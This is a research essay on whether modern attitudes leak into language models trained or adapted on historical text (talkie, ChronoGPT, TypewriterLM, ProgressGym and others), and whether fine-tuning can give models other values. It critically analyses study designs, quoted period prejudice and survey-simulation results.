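*Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model you can run* (Willison, 2026) describes how the maker of Mr. Chatterbox, a small Victorian model, looked for conversations to train it on. He first tried plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but they had too few usable exchanges. Dialogue taken from the 28,035 books in the training text also gave poor results. He finally had Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini write the conversations, which worked. Willison thinks this weakens the original claim that the model had no training material from after 1899.

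Levine and colleagues tried to avoid modern examples for talkie. They began with old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. An encyclopedia entry, for instance, easily becomes a question about its subject and an answer. They fine-tuned the base model on such pairs.

This was not enough to make talkie follow instructions well, so the team added preference training. Talkie wrote answers to machine-generated prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. The team then trained talkie to favor the answers Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, the team generated conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, selected the better ones and fine-tuned talkie on them.

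In preference training, talkie writes every answer itself, but a modern judge can still make its answers more modern. Suppose that a fraction p of its answers express some modern attitude, and that the judge compares two answers at a time. When only one of them expresses the attitude, the judge chooses that one with probability q. The fraction among the chosen answers is then

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

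Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 20% and q is 60%, a slight preference. The fraction among the chosen answers is then 23.2%. If training made the model match those answers and the process were repeated ten times, the fraction would reach 64%. This does not require adding new facts or words to the model, because the judge only selects from answers the model could already write.

Real preference training is more complicated than this, and nobody has measured which attitudes Claude favoured when it judged talkie. The effect on style is better documented, since the earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this stage. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically" and hope eventually to use vintage base models as judges.

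### Filtering modern conversations

Developers can also start from modern conversations and remove those that mention recent things. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* describes this method for the chat versions of ChronoGPT, the family of finance models with yearly cutoffs. The team asked GPT-4.1 whether each conversation contained anything unavailable or irrelevant before 2000. They kept the approximately 425,000 conversations in which GPT-4.1 found no such content and gave its answer the highest confidence score.

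The filter appears to work for well-known facts. In tests on US presidents and six major events, no version of the model correctly completed a prompt about something after its cutoff. The versions correctly completed 76 of 80 prompts about events before their cutoffs, so a lack of ability alone doesn't explain the failures. But the tests covered only a handful of famous facts, and the team warns that GPT-4.1 may have misclassified some conversations.

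The filter was not designed to remove modern style. GPT-3, a model from 2020, generated 67,136 of the examples that passed. A polite, balanced answer about how to settle a family quarrel might mention nothing from after 1999 and still reflect the style of a 2020s chatbot.

*model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests how much a filter like this can miss. Researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, removed every answer that named a model or an AI company, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. The fine-tuned models often began to identify themselves as GPT or Claude.

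The open models were modern, so they may have already learned how Claude tends to write and inferred the name from the style. A model trained only on text up to 1913 has no data about Claude and could not make that inference, but it could still learn the style, and with it the habits of answering that the style reflects.

The ChronoGPT results may be a sign that chat training makes models of different eras more alike. The team had each yearly version judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. The version from the year before the news beat the average of the others, but by less than in the team's earlier study of the base models. The team suggests that the shared chat examples drew all the versions toward one period. This is only a hypothesis, and the earlier study also used the models differently.

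If the hypothesis is right, the shared period need not be the 1990s. The team describes the examples as pre-1999, but that is true only of the facts they mention, since the examples' wording largely comes from the 2020s.

According to Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900's developer used answers that modern models had written freely. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes a version fine-tuned on 32,489 conversations, with those that expressed opinions removed. The removal was meant to focus the model on science, but it could also reduce the leakage of modern attitudes. It might make the model's manner more modern, however, since a model trained only on neutral answers may learn the studied neutrality of a modern assistant. This version was also trained further on physics texts from before 1905, so its cutoff is a few years later than its name suggests.

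Göttlich and colleagues write that they pretrained and fine-tuned Ranke-4B only on text from before each cutoff. They do not explain in their post how they obtained the fine-tuning conversations or whether a modern model helped choose them. This matters because, as Talkie's example shows, a developer could truthfully say that a vintage model wrote all the answers even if a modern model had selected them.

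### Answers made only from period words

Luo and colleagues imposed a stricter rule on TypewriterLM, the limit to words from the source passage. A program accepted an answer y based on a passage p only if

every word of y ∈ V(p) ∪ A

V(p) is the set of words in the passage, and A is the short list of permitted function words. Any number in the answer also had to appear in the passage. The program allowed small changes in word form and corrected some scanning errors.

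Suppose a cookbook advises that dough "should stand in a warm place until it has doubled in bulk". The answer "The dough should stand until doubled in bulk" would pass, but "Leave the dough to rise for an hour" would fail because "leave", "rise" and "hour" are not in the passage, even though a cook in 1900 would have understood them. The rule rejects many harmless answers in order to keep out modern wording that nobody thought to put on a list.

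The team used this method to produce two sets of examples. For the smaller set, a language model ranked the candidate answers, and the team kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus then wrote a question to fit each answer, and people reviewed the results. The team added 30 longer dialogues, half from books such as catechisms and the works of Dickens, and half from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864.

For the larger set, the researchers fine-tuned TypewriterLM on the first 1,000 examples to write questions itself. After a modern judge removed the incoherent pairs, 287,860 remained.

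Some modern influence therefore remains. Claude wrote the first questions, which served as the pattern for later ones, and modern models decided which examples were good enough to keep. If those models favored answers that sound reasonable today, they could have filtered out the period's less acceptable opinions without changing a word. This influence is weaker than that of a judge that shapes a model's own answers over many rounds, because the original passages still limit what the remaining answers can say.

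The rule may also have made TypewriterLM less useful as a chatbot. Luo and colleagues compared its answers with GPT-1900's on 376 prompts that a historical model could plausibly answer. The TypewriterLM version trained on the smaller set won 46.5% of the comparisons, and the one trained on the larger set won 42.0%. These results are disappointing for a model with more than twice GPT-1900's parameters and training text, but GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and may have favoured GPT-1900's more modern style.

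Another test measured how well the models followed precise instructions. Neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from GPT-1900. The version trained on the smaller set did worse than talkie on all four measures, while the other version differed significantly from talkie on only one. But talkie is almost twice the size of TypewriterLM and had nearly five times as much training text, so the rule is not the only possible reason for the gap.

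To measure the rule's drawbacks, the team would have to train two copies of the same base model for chat, one with the restriction and one without. They have not reported such a test. It would also help measure leakage, since any difference between the copies' opinions would have to come from the chat training.

### How clean a comparison a vintage model provides

Researchers would like to use a vintage model to find out how much an adapted model has kept from its modern training. If it takes the place of the clean model in the earlier definition of leakage, the measurement becomes

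log₂ p_adapted − log₂ p_vintage = leakage of the adapted model − leakage of the vintage model

Comparing the adapted model with the vintage model misses any leakage they share. Suppose a clean model would give some modern opinion a probability of 1/64, while the adapted model gives it 1/2 and the vintage model 1/16. The adapted model's true leakage is five bits, but the comparison measures only three because the vintage model has two bits of leakage.

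This error should usually be small for facts, since the tested vintage models could answer fewer than 1% of questions about later events. Researchers can check for leaks about the particular events they are studying. The error could be much larger for attitudes if they use a chat version of a vintage model, particularly one trained with a modern judge. An adapted model might then appear to have period opinions only because it is no more modern than a vintage model that Claude helped to train.

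The base version is a better standard because it has not gone through chat training, and likelihood scoring does not require it to hold a conversation. Its leaks come from misdated books, notes added later and transcription errors, but these probably have little effect on its general outlook.

Even a clean base version would not isolate the effect of modern training, because the two models usually differ in size and in the subjects of their training text. A vintage model that learned from badly transcribed pages may also give a low probability to any well-formed modern sentence, which would make the adapted model seem to leak more than it does. Levine and colleagues have released a modern twin of talkie, which removes only the difference in size.

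Researchers could still use the twin for a better test by continuing its pretraining on a large amount of pre-1931 text and comparing the result with the base version of talkie. Ideally, they would use talkie's own training text, but the developers have not published it. The Harvard collection would be a reasonable substitute. No one appears to have run this experiment.

To compare the models as chatbots, researchers could then give both the same chat training. Any bias in the examples would affect both, though perhaps not equally, since the adapted twin would already have learned the modern style that such training reinforces. If the two still expressed different opinions about marriage, the researchers could repeat the comparison with examples restricted to period words. A smaller difference would suggest that the chat training had contributed to it, while no change would suggest that it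 came from what the twin had learned from the web.

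## Whether present-day attitudes survive

A vintage model can give moral judgments very different from a modern chatbot's. It is much less clear whether an adapted model can, because the most relevant experiments each tested only one kind of model, and the questions differed between the two kinds.

### Why attitudes are harder to check than facts

Past attitudes are harder to look up than facts such as the founding date of the United Nations. No almanac records what people in 1850 thought about divorce, and opinion polls began too late to help. The polling company Gallup started in 1935, and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, started in 1972. Researchers therefore have no polls from the period for checking a model with a 1913 cutoff, and only polls from some years later for checking a model of 1930.

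Print is the main alternative, but it over-represents elites. The books TypewriterLM was trained on also lean towards American publications, and Luo and colleagues write that the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview".

A model also has to match the range of opinion within a period, and modern models may narrow that range. Underwood and colleagues cite a finding by Bisbee and colleagues that language models used in place of survey respondents under-represent minority opinions. A model could therefore get a period's most common view right and still understate how much people disagreed.

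Expert readers cannot easily tell whether present-day attitudes survive in a model. Raters in Underwood and colleagues' 2025 study found it hard to decide how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 would have been. No reference book specifies how much prejudice would be accurate. Luo and colleagues' tests also could not rule out social values from after 1913.

### Twelve moral questions for two models

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) directly compared the moral judgments of a vintage model, talkie-1930, with those of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI. They mainly wanted to learn how a conversation with talkie-1930 would change living people's picture of the past, and for this they needed moral questions that both models could answer.

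They began with two pools of survey questions. One held about 420 wordings, including many that Gallup first used between 1935 and 1969. The other came from the General Social Survey. For that pool, the team measured how far public agreement with each statement had moved between the earliest survey and the latest. They kept the question that had moved most in each subject area, which left 44. They then screened both pools with these rules:

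- A model of 1930 must be able to answer without knowing about any later event.
- The question must ask for a moral evaluation. The team dropped a question about whether smoking causes lung cancer because it asks for a fact.
- The wording shown to the models must contain no moral vocabulary, such as "wrong".
- Readers in 1930 and today must understand the same thing by it.
- Talkie must respond with a judgment and not a description.
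- The study's ethics approval must cover it.

The team chose twelve of the forty-one questions that passed, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. They concern married women's paid work, contraception, abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty, the physical punishment of children, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for buying guns, and employing an openly homosexual teacher.

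The team rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence. In 1936, for example, Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The models completed a sentence that began "A married woman taking a paying job". Small changes in wording mattered. Talkie completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy" as if it referred to childbirth, so the team added "deliberately".

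The team drew 25 answers to each question from each model. Every answer was a one-word verdict followed by a reason of at most twelve words. The reasons hardly ever repeated, so the team usually represented a model with one unedited answer whose verdict was on the same side as most of the others. The answer chosen for talkie on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage", and talkie's verdict on hitting a child who misbehaves was "justifiable".

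The two models gave opposing answers to ten of the twelve questions, which is clear evidence that talkie does not share a present-day chatbot's default opinions on these subjects. It is a poor measure of how far the two differ on morality in general, since they might well agree about theft or perjury. Four of the questions entered the pool because public opinion on them had changed so much, and Yakura and colleagues describe the twelve as a sample of contested positions.

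The procedure also made GPT-5.5's answers look more decisive than they were. In 94 of its first 300 answers, the model judged the question instead of taking a position. The team therefore allowed it only two directions, a restriction that talkie did not need. Talkie's verdicts were split on euthanasia and the physical punishment of children.

Reporting only the majority side can hide partial leakage. Suppose a model of 1930 with no leakage would condemn some practice in 24 of 25 answers, and talkie condemns it in 15. Both would count as condemning it, although leakage could have changed more than a third of talkie's answers. The experiment therefore shows that modern attitudes do not dominate talkie's answers, but some could still be present.

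The paper is also unclear about which version of talkie supplied the answers. In one place it describes the historical model as having no instruction tuning, which suggests the base version, but elsewhere it calls the version that participants used instruction-tuned. If the chat version supplied the twelve answers, its chat training, which used a modern judge, could have influenced them.

### The check against old polls

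After choosing the questions and answers, the team compared talkie's majority verdicts with the oldest available poll on each of the eight Gallup questions. Talkie was on the same side as the public on five. The team also reports five out of seven, excluding abortion because the 1962 poll asked about a particular case.

Five out of eight is not much better than guessing. If someone tossed a coin for each question, the chance of matching at least five polls would be

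(56 + 28 + 8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 93/256 = 36%

The four figures in brackets are the number of ways to match exactly five, six, seven and eight polls. The chance of matching five or more out of seven is 23%.

The paper does not report how often GPT-5.5 matched the same polls. Since the two models disagreed on ten of the twelve questions, GPT-5.5 must have matched between one and five of the eight polls, depending on which two questions they answered alike. It may have matched as many as talkie did, so the comparison does not establish that talkie is closer to past public opinion.

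A mismatch with the polls doesn't prove leakage either. Gallup's questions about married women's work date from the Depression, when many people saw working wives as taking jobs from men, but Talkie's training text ends when the Depression had barely begun. The polls also reached people who never published anything. Yakura and colleagues accept much of this, and treat agreement with the polls as evidence about the model's "voice" rather than a test of what people thought in 1930.

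### What the conversations did to participants

For the main experiment, the team recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. The study tested the *illusion of moral decline*, the common belief that people used to be kinder and more honest than they are now. Repeated surveys since the mid-twentieth century give little support to this belief.

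Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They then learned which kind of model they had, asked it a few questions, and tried to predict how it would complete four of the twelve sentences. They had up to three attempts at each sentence and received a score after each one. After a final free conversation, they answered the same rating questions again. The table shows the averages before and after. Perceived decline is the rating for people today minus the rating for people 100 years ago, so a negative number means the participant thought people had become worse.

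| | Talkie, before | Talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| People 20 years ago | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.45 |
| Perceived decline over 100 years | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
| Share who thought people now value morality less than 100 years ago | 61.2% | 40.5% | 53.8% | 50.4% |

Talkie's participants lowered their opinion of the past and kept their opinion of the present. Their perceived decline shrank by 0.79 points more than the other group's (95% interval 0.44 to 1.15). They mostly said their own values had not changed.

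The random assignment makes it very likely that the difference came from the models and how the team presented them. The experiment does not show that the participants' new picture of 1930 was accurate. A caricature full of invented bigotry would probably have lowered their ratings too, and the twelve questions covered subjects where the past looks worst to many people today. Participants also knew they were talking to a model of 1930, and nobody talked to a modern model with the same label. Yakura and colleagues suggest a follow-up with talkie's modern twin for a closer comparison. They measured the effect only minutes after the conversation, so it may not last.

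In the free conversations, participants often asked talkie about women, race and homosexuality, and some pointed out that its answers endorsed equality in general but were harsh about particular groups. Many writers before 1930 combined these attitudes, so the contradiction could be authentic. It could also be leakage from modern chat training, which might have taught the model to make polite general statements about equality without changing its answers on specific cases. Asking the base version the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

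The experiment included no adapted model. GPT-5.5 answered with no old text to learn from and no instruction to imitate 1930. The results therefore mark two ends of a scale, and an adapted model could fall anywhere on it.

### Nine centuries from one modern model

An earlier project did adapt modern models with the aim of changing their values. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, were worried that AI systems trained on present-day opinions could make those opinions permanent, including any that later generations would reject. They wanted to test training methods that let a model keep up with moral change, and for that they needed stand-ins for people of past centuries. They made them as follows:

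1. Collect 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, mainly books, pamphlets and legal documents, and sort it by century. If only a range of dates is known, use the middle year.
2. Remove catalogue notes, stray symbols and tables with a set of rules, which deleted about 15% of the characters.
3. Give the remaining text in small pieces to Mistral-7B, a modern language model, to correct scanning errors, remove editors' additions and translate old or foreign language into modern English.
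4. Continue the pretraining of two modern Meta models, Llama 3 with 8 billion and with 70 billion parameters, separately on the text of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. This produced 18 models.
5. Fine-tune each one on about 3,000 questions and answers from existing modern collections. GPT-4 selected examples that seemed "timeless" and "value-neutral".

The third step is a serious problem for studying leakage because the models learned from a modern model's version of period text, not the original wording. Mistral had instructions to stay faithful to the content, and a sentence condemning usury can survive translation into modern English. But a translator has to choose modern words for old moral ideas, and those words carry modern associations.

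One printed sample, dated 1831, quotes *The Merchant of Venice*, but the cleaning model probably changed the line. Shakespeare's character worries about rocks "touching but my gentle vessel's side", which became "Which vessel touches me gently" in the sample. Another sample is dated 1269 but comes from *The Lady Poverty*, an English book with a transcriber's note still attached. Nobody wrote English like that in 1269, so the text must be a much later translation. The thirteenth-century model therefore learned at least partly from later language, regardless of what Llama had kept.

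The fifth step adds a smaller risk, since even neutral examples can teach the manner of a modern assistant. The paper includes one answer from the thirteenth-century model with 70 billion parameters, to a question about the relation between God and the King. The answer begins with God's authority over all creation, as a medieval writer might, but then adds, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". A subject of Henry III would hardly have described his own king's position as a belief common in many monarchies. The sentence describes the belief from the outside, which looks like a trace of modern attitudes. The twenty-first-century model's answer to almost the same question is more openly detached and says that the relationship varies with the culture. The researchers selected these two samples, so they only illustrate what could happen.

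### What the value scores can and cannot separate

Qiu and colleagues measured each model's values on 19 dimensions. They took 1,868 questions from existing tests of moral choices, moral foundations and worldviews, and expanded the set to 5,104 by adding new phrasings and situations. One question asks whether a student who has missed an assignment should accept the consequences or invent a family tragedy. Another asks how to interpret a discovery about the origin of the universe, and one possible answer is that it confirms God's purpose.

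For each question, they averaged the probability of the relevant answer over several phrasings and added it to the score for its dimension. This gave each model a list of 19 numbers. They then compared the lists of two models, a and b, by cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The sums run over the dimensions, and a result of 1 means that the two models have the same relative priorities.

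The models' worldviews generally became less similar as the centuries they represented grew further apart, but their moral foundations, such as care for others, fairness and respect for authority, remained highly similar across all nine centuries. The team suggests that these basic parts of morality have changed little in 800 years.

The nine models' moral judgments would also be similar if they had all kept Llama's. The models share an origin, the same chat examples and the same modern cleaning, all of which make their scores more alike. High similarity therefore cannot show whether morals stayed the same across the centuries or the models kept modern ones. Falling similarity on worldviews is better evidence that the training changed something, because the models for different centuries differ mainly in their text, but it does not show how much of the modern worldview remained.

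The measure itself may also hide differences. Because all the scores are positive, two lists can point in nearly the same direction even if the models disagree. Take three dimensions and invented scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for one model, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for another. The first leans towards "yes" on two dimensions where the second leans towards "no". Their similarity is still

(0.21 + 0.24 + 0.25) / (1.049 × 0.707) = 0.94

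Qiu and colleagues later trained a second set of models to capture historical values better, and compared them with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version. They present those results only in charts, and even exact figures would be hard to interpret. Meta's version had different and much more extensive chat training, so any gap between it and the thirteenth-century model could come from that training rather than the old text. A better control would be the original Llama trained on the same 3,000 chat examples and no historical text. The twenty-first-century model comes close, since it went through every step with mostly recent writing.

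The training text did show some change across the centuries. The team had GPT-4 rate sample passages for religion, democracy and other themes, then trained a simple statistical model to extend the ratings to all the text. Ratings for religion peaked in the sixteenth century, during the Reformation, and fell sharply after the seventeenth. These estimates are rough, and for the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries the religion ratings were less accurate than a constant guess. But if the change in the texts is real and the models' moral scores barely move, either the questions don't detect the change or the adaptation failed to transfer it to the models.

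Qiu and colleagues write that their evaluations suggest "limited ability" to reflect historical trends in values, and they list the effectiveness of the training as a weakness to fix. Their default settings, which reduced the size of the parameter updates to a small fraction of the maximum by the middle of training, may have contributed. The questions may also have contributed by bringing back Llama's modern voice, since they are in present-day English and often describe present-day situations, such as a missed university assignment.

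ProgressGym is therefore weak evidence that modern attitudes survive adaptation. The result fits that conclusion, but the design would have made survival look likely even if period text could remove those attitudes. A cleaner test would use the books' original wording, ask at least some of the questions in period language, and include a vintage model for comparison. Too little thirteenth-century English survives to train such a model, but several exist for the nineteenth century.

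### Reproduced prejudice as evidence of fidelity

Some builders of vintage models point to offensive output as a sign that the training worked. Kocur (2026) makes this argument in *Wieszcz-XIX* and also tries to measure how often such output occurs. Kocur trained three small models from scratch, the largest with 349 million parameters, on 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918.

The middle-sized model responded to the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with a stock antisemitic figure, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model wrote a dry demographic report with invented and contradictory numbers. The phrase was a common newspaper heading of the time and tends to elicit this kind of writing, so these examples show only that the models can produce it.

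For a fairer test, Kocur used the beginnings of real period documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model wrote 2,577 continuations, and a word list flagged the 320 (12.4%) that mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of these in random order and judged three to be prejudiced. If that proportion held for all 320, about 1.2% of the 2,577 continuations would be prejudiced. But with only three cases, the true figure could plausibly be several times lower or higher.

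Modern AI judges did not make the estimate more precise. Kocur had five language models judge 301 continuations from an earlier version of the screen, using written criteria for what counts as prejudice. The share judged prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%, depending on the model. Rewording the criteria changed any one judge's figure by at most 1.7 percentage points, so most of the disagreement came from the judges themselves. An experiment that relied on one judge could report a large difference in attitudes that another judge would not find.

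Kocur argues that reproducing the prejudice of the period is evidence that a model has learned its texts without cleaning them up. The argument has some merit, since Polish print of the period contained a great deal of antisemitic and nationalist writing, and a model that never produced any would be suspect. But the presence of prejudice is much weaker evidence that a model is faithful to its texts than its absence would be that the model is not. The modern web contains antisemitism too, and Kocur did not run the screen on the two modern Polish models used elsewhere in the study, which might have produced just as much. A model that exaggerates the bigotry of the past would also pass, more easily than an accurate one.

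A better test would compare the model's writing with real texts, as Kocur did for spelling. Before the First World War, many Polish publications spelled words such as *komisja* ("commission") with a *y*, as *komisya*. In the largest model's writing, 27% of the words that could take either form had the newer spelling, compared with 33% in period documents held back from training. The two modern models used the newer spelling at least 95% of the time. When given four period passages with only the older spelling, they still used the newer one in 45% and 77% of cases.

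The same method would work for prejudice. Readers could apply one set of criteria to unlabelled passages from the model, modern models and the held-back documents. A faithful model should match the documents in how often it expresses prejudice, against whom and in what kind of writing. Less prejudice than in the documents would suggest modern influence, while more would suggest caricature or a bias in the training text. Even a match would show only that the model reflects what Polish periodicals printed, since they supplied about four-fifths of the text.

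### An experiment with all three kinds of model

None of these projects tested a modern model, an adapted version of it and a vintage model on the same moral questions. Such a test could use talkie's modern twin, copies of the twin adapted with 10 million to 10 billion tokens of pre-1931 text, and the base version of talkie.

Researchers would also need copies of the twin trained further on the same amounts of present-day text. Any extra training can shift a model's answers, and these copies would show how much the answers shift without historical text.

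Twelve questions would be too few, as the coin-toss calculation shows. Researchers could start with the 41 that passed Yakura and colleagues' screening and reword suitable ones from ProgressGym's 5,104. They should include subjects debated at length in old books, such as the death penalty, and subjects seldom discussed there, such as a patient's consent to surgery. If modern attitudes survive because of gaps in the old books, adaptation should change answers on the first kind of subject much more than on the second. Researchers should also include questions on which the modern and vintage models already agree, to check that adaptation does not change answers at random.

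Each question needs a modern and a period wording. "Should women have equal rights in marriage?" might become "Ought a wife to stand upon the same footing in law as her husband?" Historians would have to confirm that the two mean the same thing. Researchers would compare the probabilities the models give to several set answers on each side, rather than have them write free answers. This avoids both chat training and disagreements among AI judges. The set answers also need careful wording, or a model could give one side a higher probability merely because its style is more familiar.

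For each question, let m, a and v be the probability of the present-day answer in the modern, adapted and vintage models. The share of the modern attitude that survives is then

survival = (a − v) / (m − v)

A value of 1 means adaptation changed nothing, and 0 means the adapted model matches the vintage one. A negative value means the adapted model has overshot the vintage one, which would be a sign of caricature. The formula is useful only if m and v are far apart, so it suits questions like the ten on which talkie and GPT-5.5 disagreed.

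The following table uses invented numbers for the question about marriage.

| | Modern wording | Period wording |
|---|---|---|
| Modern model (m) | 90% | 85% |
| Adapted model (a) | 62% | 36% |
| Vintage model (v) | 20% | 15% |
| Survival | 42/70 = 0.6 | 21/70 = 0.3 |

In this example, 60% of the modern attitude survives when the question is worded in modern language and 30% when the wording is old-fashioned. Changing the wording moves the adapted model by 26 points and each of the other models by only 5. This pattern would suggest that modern wording had made the adapted model return to a modern voice. If 60% survived with either wording, the wording would not be the cause, and users could not avoid the problem by rephrasing their questions.

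Comparing different amounts of text would show whether training on more old text can remove present-day attitudes. If survival fell steadily and approached zero at a billion tokens, adaptation could replace training from scratch for many purposes, since a billion tokens is less than half a percent of what talkie was trained on. If survival levelled off at 0.3, more old text of the same kind would not help. The result may well differ between topics, so an average over all the questions could mislead.

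Any modern attitudes that leaked into talkie would still affect the scale, because the formula assumes talkie has none. Researchers could check talkie against books from the 1920s that neither model was trained on. Historians who hadn't seen the models' answers would read a random sample of passages on each subject and count how many take each side. For married women's work, they might find approval in a quarter of the passages. If talkie's probability of expressing approval were close to that when it continued the same kinds of writing, it would be a reasonable standard for the attitudes found in print at the time.

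## What this means for giving a model any other set of values

Adapting a modern model to 1850 is one case of giving a model values other than those it learned in its original training. A polling firm might want simulated voters, and a church might want an adviser that reflects its teaching. Underwood and colleagues suggested in 2025 that fine-tuning might eventually help models represent different social standpoints as well as different periods. If present-day attitudes can survive training on old books, a model's default attitudes could survive these adaptations too.

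### The argument and an example

The argument runs as follows:

1. A modern model has default attitudes, which come from its pretraining and chat training.
2. Adaptation changes the model's style and its answers to common questions first.
3. On subjects that the new material does not cover, the default attitudes return.
4. A model adapted to the values of another culture, religion or community will therefore look right on familiar questions and revert on new ones.

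Suppose a Mennonite church, whose members reject military service, fine-tunes a model on its teaching about war, oaths and marriage. The model answers questions about conscription as a member would. But when someone asks where to invest a pension, it recommends a cheap index fund and does not mention that the fund owns shares in arms manufacturers. That is standard advice and would suit most people. Only someone who knew the church well and thought to ask about pensions would find the problem.

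The historical evidence for this argument is uneven. Models clearly keep later word senses after adaptation, but ProgressGym, which adapted models to change their values, could not separate attitudes that survived adaptation from the effects of its own design. Research on living populations fills part of the gap, because real people have answered the same questions as the models.

### Default opinions in simulated respondents

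Researchers have looked for default opinions mainly by asking models to answer survey questions as a described person, then comparing many such answers with a real survey. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate its warmth towards 11 social and political groups. The model under-represented minority opinions, but its average scores were still close to those in the American National Election Study for 2016–2020, which can happen when nearly every individual answer is too close to the average.

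Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, also found too little variation, along with a strong bias on each topic that varied randomly from one topic to the next. They call this pattern *machine bias*. If they are right, a builder can't correct a model by telling it to be more conservative or more religious across the board, because its errors have no consistent direction.

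Other results do suggest a consistent direction. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of five GPT models with the Integrated Values Surveys, in which every model's values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The two findings are compatible, because a model's answers could be closest to these countries' on average and still err unpredictably on individual questions.

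More recent models have not solved the problem. In *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) gave models the demographic and political traits of real Americans and compared their answers with a real poll. According to figures quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models' estimates of Donald Trump's approval and of voting intention in congressional elections were off by 4 to 23 percentage points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and errors reached 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", which about 3% of people chose. Verasight, which published Morris's study, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.

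*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* casts some doubt on this line of research. The researchers gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers randomised the order of the answers, the models chose almost at random, regardless of their size or training text. A model that chooses at random has no default attitude. But the survey mostly covers circumstances such as housing and work, and a model has no house or job to report, so random answers to those questions don't show that it lacks a typical answer about divorce.

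The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the first premise. On many topics, a chat model has a typical answer and departs from it too rarely. It is less clear whether these answers form a coherent outlook.

### Fifteen questions for training, six for testing

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) came closest to testing the argument directly. It used data from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, trust, politics and morality. Ziaei selected 21 questions and respondents from twelve countries, fine-tuned models on the answers to 15 of the questions, and tested them on the other six. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words and asked for that person's answer as a single number. The descriptions included age, sex, country, religion, trust in other people and two summary measures of values.

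Ziaei measured how often a model gave the person's actual answer, and also how much its answers varied:

spread retained = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of the people's answers

A value of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and 0 means everyone gets the same answer. The table shows one family of models, starting with Meta's base model Llama 3.1 70B, then the stages of chat training that turned it into Tulu 3, and then Ziaei's training on the survey. The Western countries are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

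| Model | Accuracy | Spread retained | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| The same model, after survey training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Survey training raised accuracy on the six unseen questions by 8.2 points, so some of what the model learned carried over. This counts against the strict form of the argument, in which the model reverts completely. The gain looks smaller when compared with two simple rules. The trained model scored exactly halfway between giving everyone each question's most common answer, which would score 52.6%, and giving everyone their own country's most common answer, which would score 63.2%. The descriptions may also have helped the model,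 because two of the six test questions contributed to their summary measures of values. Leaving those two questions out did not change the overall pattern.

Most of the variation disappeared in the first stage of chat training, before any training on survey data. (The base model's questions were in a different format, which may explain part of the change.) A developer who wants to represent a range of opinion may therefore do better to start from a base model than from a finished chatbot.

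Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model has to make a single guess. A sixty-word description can't determine what a person thinks, and two people with the same description get the same best guess. Ziaei estimates that a perfect guesser would retain about 0.31 of the spread on average. The trained model retained more than twice that in Western countries, but only 0.25 in Kenya, 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. In those three countries, it seems to have ignored differences in the descriptions.

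Adding randomness did not help. When Ziaei sampled answers from the model's own probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, only 3.7% changed. Ziaei also tried a different kind of training, which rewarded a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for answers that were popular among people in the same country. This raised its accuracy from 38.4% to 47.5% but made the problem worse, reducing its spread from 0.73 to 0.21.

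A small example shows why. Suppose 60% of a group would answer yes and 40% no, and each answer earns a reward equal to its popularity. A model that always answers yes earns 0.6. A model that matches the group, with 60% yes and 40% no, earns on average only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Training on this reward therefore favours the model that never expresses the minority view.

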